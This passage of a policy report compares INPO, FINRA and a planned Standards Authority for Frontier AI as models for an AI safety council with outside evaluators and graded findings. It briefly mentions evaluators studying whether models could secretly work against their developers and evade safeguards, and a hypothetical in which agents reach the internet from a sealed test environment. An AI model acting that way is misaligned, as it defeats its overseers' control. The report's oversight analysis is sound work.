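The shutdown alone did not change the company's leadership. The senior executives kept their jobs for about nine months while the plant earned nothing, and left soon after Pate's letter. The letter probably mattered because the NRC had to approve any restart, and directors could guess what it would think of a plan that the industry's own experts had rejected. INPO's earlier warnings had gone unheeded for years, which supports the reading that INPO was powerless and the regulator brought about the change. But INPO had an advantage over a government agency in criticizing the management, since its advice came from people who ran reactors themselves.

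The earlier failure was partly due to the reporting line, because INPO had been sending its warnings to the executives it later judged to be the main problem. A council that reports only to chief executives would have the same weakness. It also needs to report to a body that can replace them, which in most companies is the board.

### Should the grades be secret?

INPO does not publish its grades or evaluation reports. It argues that plant staff would hide mistakes from visitors whose notes might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The objection is that people who live near a reactor have more at stake than the executives in the closed meeting. Residents near Peach Bottom, for example, could not find out how worried the industry's inspectors were.

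Public Citizen's energy group sued the NRC to obtain some of the reports that INPO had given it. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government. It held that an agency may withhold commercial information that a company supplied voluntarily if the company would not normally release it. The ruling made it harder for the public to obtain INPO's reports, which made it easier for INPO to share them with the NRC.

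Publicity might not have helped much at Peach Bottom. The NRC's published assessments of the plant also criticized how the company ran it, and they did not bring about the necessary changes either. But secrecy is more tolerable in nuclear power than it would be in AI, because the public can read the NRC's inspection reports even though it cannot read INPO's. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the nearest American equivalent to the NRC for AI models, stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026. If an AI council also graded developers in private, outsiders would have little information except what the companies chose to release.

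A council could limit the damage by publishing the date and scope of each evaluation immediately and the grade a year later. The developer would have time to fix the weakness, and knowing that the grade would be published would encourage it to do so quickly.

### How much credit INPO deserves

Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at American reactors, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO's training programmes and evaluations probably helped, but the NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with non-members, but nobody can do the same for INPO because every utility joined it.

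Having both an industry body and a regulator did not prevent every failure. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the early warning in 1977, found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a liner about a centimetre thick was holding back the pressurized cooling water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion, and the NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that found it.

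After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies set up a safety institute like INPO. The commission warned them to keep the institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, which had often opposed stricter safety rules. The companies created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but placed it inside that lobby, so critics could question its independence from the start.

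Most nuclear utilities were also regional monopolies in 1979, so an engineer from an Ohio utility could inspect a plant in Pennsylvania without learning anything that would help the Ohio utility win customers. AI developers compete directly, and a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see a competitor's plans.

### When a warning reaches an AI company's board

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have given directors a reason to take safety warnings seriously. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria traced to Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors for failing to oversee the company's most important risk. A Delaware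 judge let a similar case proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX, and it settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

A council could use this duty without having any authority. If it wrote to a developer's directors that the company's test environments failed to contain its agents, the letter would be evidence of what they knew if the case later went to court. The independent board committees in the White House accord would be the obvious recipients. Directors of private companies have the same duty, and Blue Bell was privately held, but a stock market listing adds many shareholders who could sue. Anthropic gained such shareholders in November 2026, when it went public in the largest initial offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. These lawsuits are hard to win, though, because directors who set up a reasonable reporting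 system in good faith are usually safe from liability, even if the system fails.

Outside evaluators have begun to produce the findings that such a letter would need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has since started working with some, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

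- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training.

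The evaluators have deep access, including to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This goes further than INPO's access in one respect, because they can study a system while the company is still building it. But unlike a utility, which cannot choose which colleagues INPO sends, OpenAI chose its evaluators. Each organisation also answers a different question, so their reports will not produce a single grade comparable with Anthropic's. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

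### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders promised to advance safety research, develop technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions. The Forum has since published guidance on testing and helped fund outside research. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

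This resembles INPO's circulation of news about accidents and near misses among plants, the lack of which mattered at Three Mile Island. Unlike INPO, the Forum sends no evaluation teams into its members' laboratories, gives no grades and cannot punish a member that ignores its guidance.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the company increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI helped found the Forum and had been a member for more than three years by then. Their statement suggests that a body that only circulates information and guidance had not given one of its best-connected members enough confidence in the others.

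The essay proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. OpenAI will publish its progress in perplexity and suggests using it alongside other tests to define thresholds for stricter safeguards. Developers could then see how close a rival is to a threshold. But perplexity measures a model's ability, while INPO's grades measure how well a company controls its plant. A developer could score very well on perplexity and still control its model badly. OpenAI proposes to judge progress past the first threshold by how well people can monitor the model, which is closer to what INPO grades but harder to express as a single number.

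### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea for a stronger body came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called in July 2026 for an American-led organisation that would examine the most powerful models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He expected industry to provide most of the money, because testing on this scale needs highly paid staff and a lot of computing power.

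Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work publicly on 15 September. Stan reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support. The White House had told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting.

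The same account lists four functions for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- certify independent auditors.

The last function would fill a gap in the White House accord, which requires an external auditor but does not define who qualifies. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought the Commerce Department's centre lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add to its work, but they had not settled how to avoid duplicating it.

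The authority would have a chief executive, a chair and a scientific adviser, unlike the leaderless bodies some founders might prefer. Candidates under discussion in September included Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. The group considered Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, for scientific adviser. It had not yet approached all the candidates. Barnes's candidacy shows how small this field is, since METR already evaluates OpenAI's models and the authority would certify evaluators.

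The authority does not appear to have launched by early December, and until it does, its functions are only proposals. The best evidence is the companies' statements of 30 November. Altman and Brockman describe common standards as something developers must still work together to establish. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reviews progress since September and mentions the embedded evaluators and the White House accord, but no new authority. The reported target was the end of 2026 or early 2027, so a launch may be close.

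### Who would write the rules

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk separately told Trump that they disliked the plan for a body modelled on FINRA, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal. They asked who would run it and feared that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up. All three men later signed the White House accord, so its six signatories include the three companies behind the authority and three whose leaders opposed a version of it. Any council that seats all six will include both sides of this disagreement.

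Their complaint has merit. The authority would decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations but might fall under the standards later. They could then face rules that their competitors had already written.

The founders' commercial position makes this worse. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many of the laboratories' safety concerns are sincere but thinks cheaper rivals make the laboratories vulnerable. The article cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were a little over four months behind the leading closed ones. If a testing rule delayed every release by two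 months, a rich laboratory would lose some revenue, but a small challenger could lose most of the time in which its model was competitive.

The opponents have interests too, since Nvidia sells more chips when developers train more models, and Meta and xAI are trying to catch up with the leaders. The three founders have the most experience of the dangers that the standards would address, so leaving them out would produce worse rules. INPO's founders also wrote the rules for their own industry, but they had almost nobody to shut out because American utilities had practically stopped ordering new reactors. FINRA is a better guide to self-regulation in a market that new firms want to enter.

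### How FINRA works

Congress allowed brokers to form self-regulatory associations in 1938. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the largest of these associations merged with part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, licenses their brokers and examines their conduct.

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join FINRA. It can demand a member's records, question its employees under oath, and suspend anyone who refuses. It can also fine or expel members. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation over misleading information, service failures and other faults.

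The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, can change them and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes. FINRA's board also has more public members than industry members. A small broker that objects to a rule favouring large ones can therefore complain to people who do not work for its competitors.

Even with these powers, FINRA has missed serious wrongdoing. A 2009 review for its board found that its examiners had failed to follow up on warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion, partly through a brokerage that FINRA oversaw.

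The courts have also limited what a private body may do alone. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel a firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business at once, and the judges thought that letting a private organisation use that power without government review was probably unconstitutional. If Congress made membership of an AI authority compulsory, it would probably need to put a government agency above that authority for the same reason.

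### Four points of comparison

| | INPO | FINRA | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | No law requires it, but every nuclear utility belongs and the insurer expects it | Required by federal law | Not decided |
| Access to members' sites | Regular visits by evaluation teams | Legal right to records and testimony | Support for third-party tests; its own tests under discussion |
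| Penalties | Poor grades before peers, higher premiums, letters to the board | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None announced |
| Regulator able to step in | NRC, which can close a plant | SEC, which can overrule FINRA and bring its own cases | None in the present plan |

The planned authority is described as modeled on FINRA, but so far it has little of what gives FINRA its power. As planned, it would be closer to INPO, but without INPO's insurer and regulator. The three founders could still bind themselves by contract to admit inspectors and pay fines, though a rival that stayed out would face neither. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. An authority that penalized members for moving too fast would give the plaintiffs more support for their claim.

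### What an advisory council could borrow

**Access** is the easiest of the four to copy, because it needs only the members' consent. Each developer could agree in the council's charter to admit evaluators every six months. INPO borrows staff from other members, which would not work among competitors, so the evaluators should come from independent organisations. The council, not the company under review, should choose them. They should use the same core tests at every company, so that a chief executive could see how the company compared with others.

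A council can copy INPO's softer penalties too. A grade orders nobody to do anything, so giving one requires no decision authority. Suppose evaluators find that one developer's agents can reach the internet from a supposedly sealed test environment. The charter could set out what happens next:

1. The evaluators tell the developer's safety team at once.
2. Within two weeks, the chief executive receives the finding and a grade.
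3. At the next meeting, the chief executives see one another's grades.
4. If the weakness is still there after 60 days, the finding goes to the independent committee of the developer's board.

At Peach Bottom, Pate sent that last letter as head of an organisation with a large staff and the industry's backing. In a council without a chair, each member might prefer to let another company start the dispute. The charter should therefore make the letter automatic and require the head of the secretariat to sign it, so that no member has to propose it.

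The letter would still need consequences behind it. No federal law requires frontier developers to insure against the damage their models cause, so a council cannot count on an insurer to raise premiums for a bad grade. But if large customers, such as banks and manufacturers, each asked for a developer's latest grade before signing a contract, a poor grade would cost the developer sales. The customers would have to make those decisions separately, because a joint refusal to buy could break competition law.

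Compulsory membership and a regulator with power to intervene need legislation, which is currently most likely in California. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November 2026 experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing and have the power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. The state has already passed laws on independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, but the shutdown power is still a proposal. Amodei has asked for a similar federal power to halt development temporarily, and The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made federal safety legislation more likely.

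A council founded before such a law passes could include a clause in its charter that commits members to let the secretariat send unresolved findings to any regulator that later gains the power to act on them. Developers would be more willing to accept this clause now, before they know which of them will have the first unresolved finding.
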